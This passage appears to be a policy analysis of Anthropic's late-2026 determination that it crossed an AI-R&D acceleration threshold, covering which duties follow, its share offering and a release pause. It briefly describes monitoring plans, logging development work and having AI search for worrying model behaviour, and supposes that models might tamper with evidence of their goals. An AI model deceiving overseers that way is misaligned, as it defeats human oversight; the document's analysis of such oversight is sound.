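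It is also unclear which answer would have suited the company commercially. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $56 billion to $62.5 billion before expenses. Some investors would pay more for a company whose products improve twice as fast, while others would worry about new restrictions or the loss of human control that the filing warns of. Understating the acceleration also carried a legal risk, since buyers can sue over a misleading registration statement.

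### What Anthropic had to do next

The determination had few automatic consequences.

| Step | What it depends on after November 10 |
|---|---|
| Discuss in the next Risk Report whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold | Nothing further, since every report must cover this |
| Get an outside review of that report | Anthropic concludes that a model in the report is highly capable, and the public version is significantly redacted |
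| Publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days | Anthropic determines that this model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly |
| Delay development | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and one of two conditions about competitors holds |
| Record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for problems | Anthropic's progress towards a public goal |
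| Protect models even against well-resourced, state-backed thieves | Whether Anthropic chooses to follow its own recommendation to the industry |

Most of the binding steps depend on a "highly capable" *model*, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold as a company because of what it expected from future models, but it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met it. On a narrow reading, Anthropic has therefore crossed the threshold without having any "highly capable" model. If that is still true when it publishes the next Risk Report, it could redact the report heavily without being required to get an outside review.

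A broader reading is possible, because the threshold is partly about the pace of a company's progress, which is not a property of any single model. One could argue that once the pace has doubled, the models that produced the doubling are highly capable. Under either reading, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review, and Anthropic has already voluntarily let METR examine private evidence. But it would be better for the policy to settle the point before the next report, since otherwise Anthropic will be interpreting its own duty when it might apply.

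The promise to delay covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop" as well as existing ones, so the determination brings Anthropic closer to having to delay. But Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that it is alone in the lead, because OpenAI's models have also improved quickly this year. The other condition would require it to know a great deal about every competitor's safeguards. Anthropic can therefore conclude that its research is accelerating dramatically and still have no duty to slow down.

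The public goals are more ambitious. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It also plans unconventional research into security, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside participants in its reward programme do. Outsiders will be able to follow some of this work in the Risk Reports, but Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments.

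For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends much more at this threshold. A developer should make a strong argument that even its most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the models have no dangerous goals, while accounting for the possibility that they have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic has not committed to following these recommendations, so falling short of them would not be a breach, although the determination makes doing so more awkward for the company.

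Because the policy no longer promises a pause, the admission in the November decision had comparatively minor consequences for Anthropic. That probably made an honest answer easier, which is an advantage of the 2026 rewrite. But it also makes the decision weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if crossing a threshold forced it to stop.

### The pause in new releases

On November 30, Anthropic did take a costly step. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The stated aim was to make sure that safety and security measures keep up with development.

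The same worry lies behind the threshold, but the stated aim would make sense whether or not Anthropic had crossed it, and the November determination did not by itself require a pause. The policy allows a voluntary pause, and a defender can cite this one as a case where discretion produced more caution than the text demands. A critic can answer that Anthropic is free to end the pause by the same discretion.

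A pause in general release also addresses only part of the danger. It keeps new models away from members of the public who might misuse them, but it does not stop the acceleration that METR measured, which happens inside the company as staff use unreleased models to build the next ones. Amodei had called in September for the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. To learn whether Anthropic itself had slowed, outsiders would need internal measurements like those METR analysed in the autumn.

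The pause itself is easier to observe. If Anthropic released a much stronger model to the general public next week, everyone would know the pause was over. But if it released a small improvement to an existing model, someone would first have to decide whether it counted as new and advanced.
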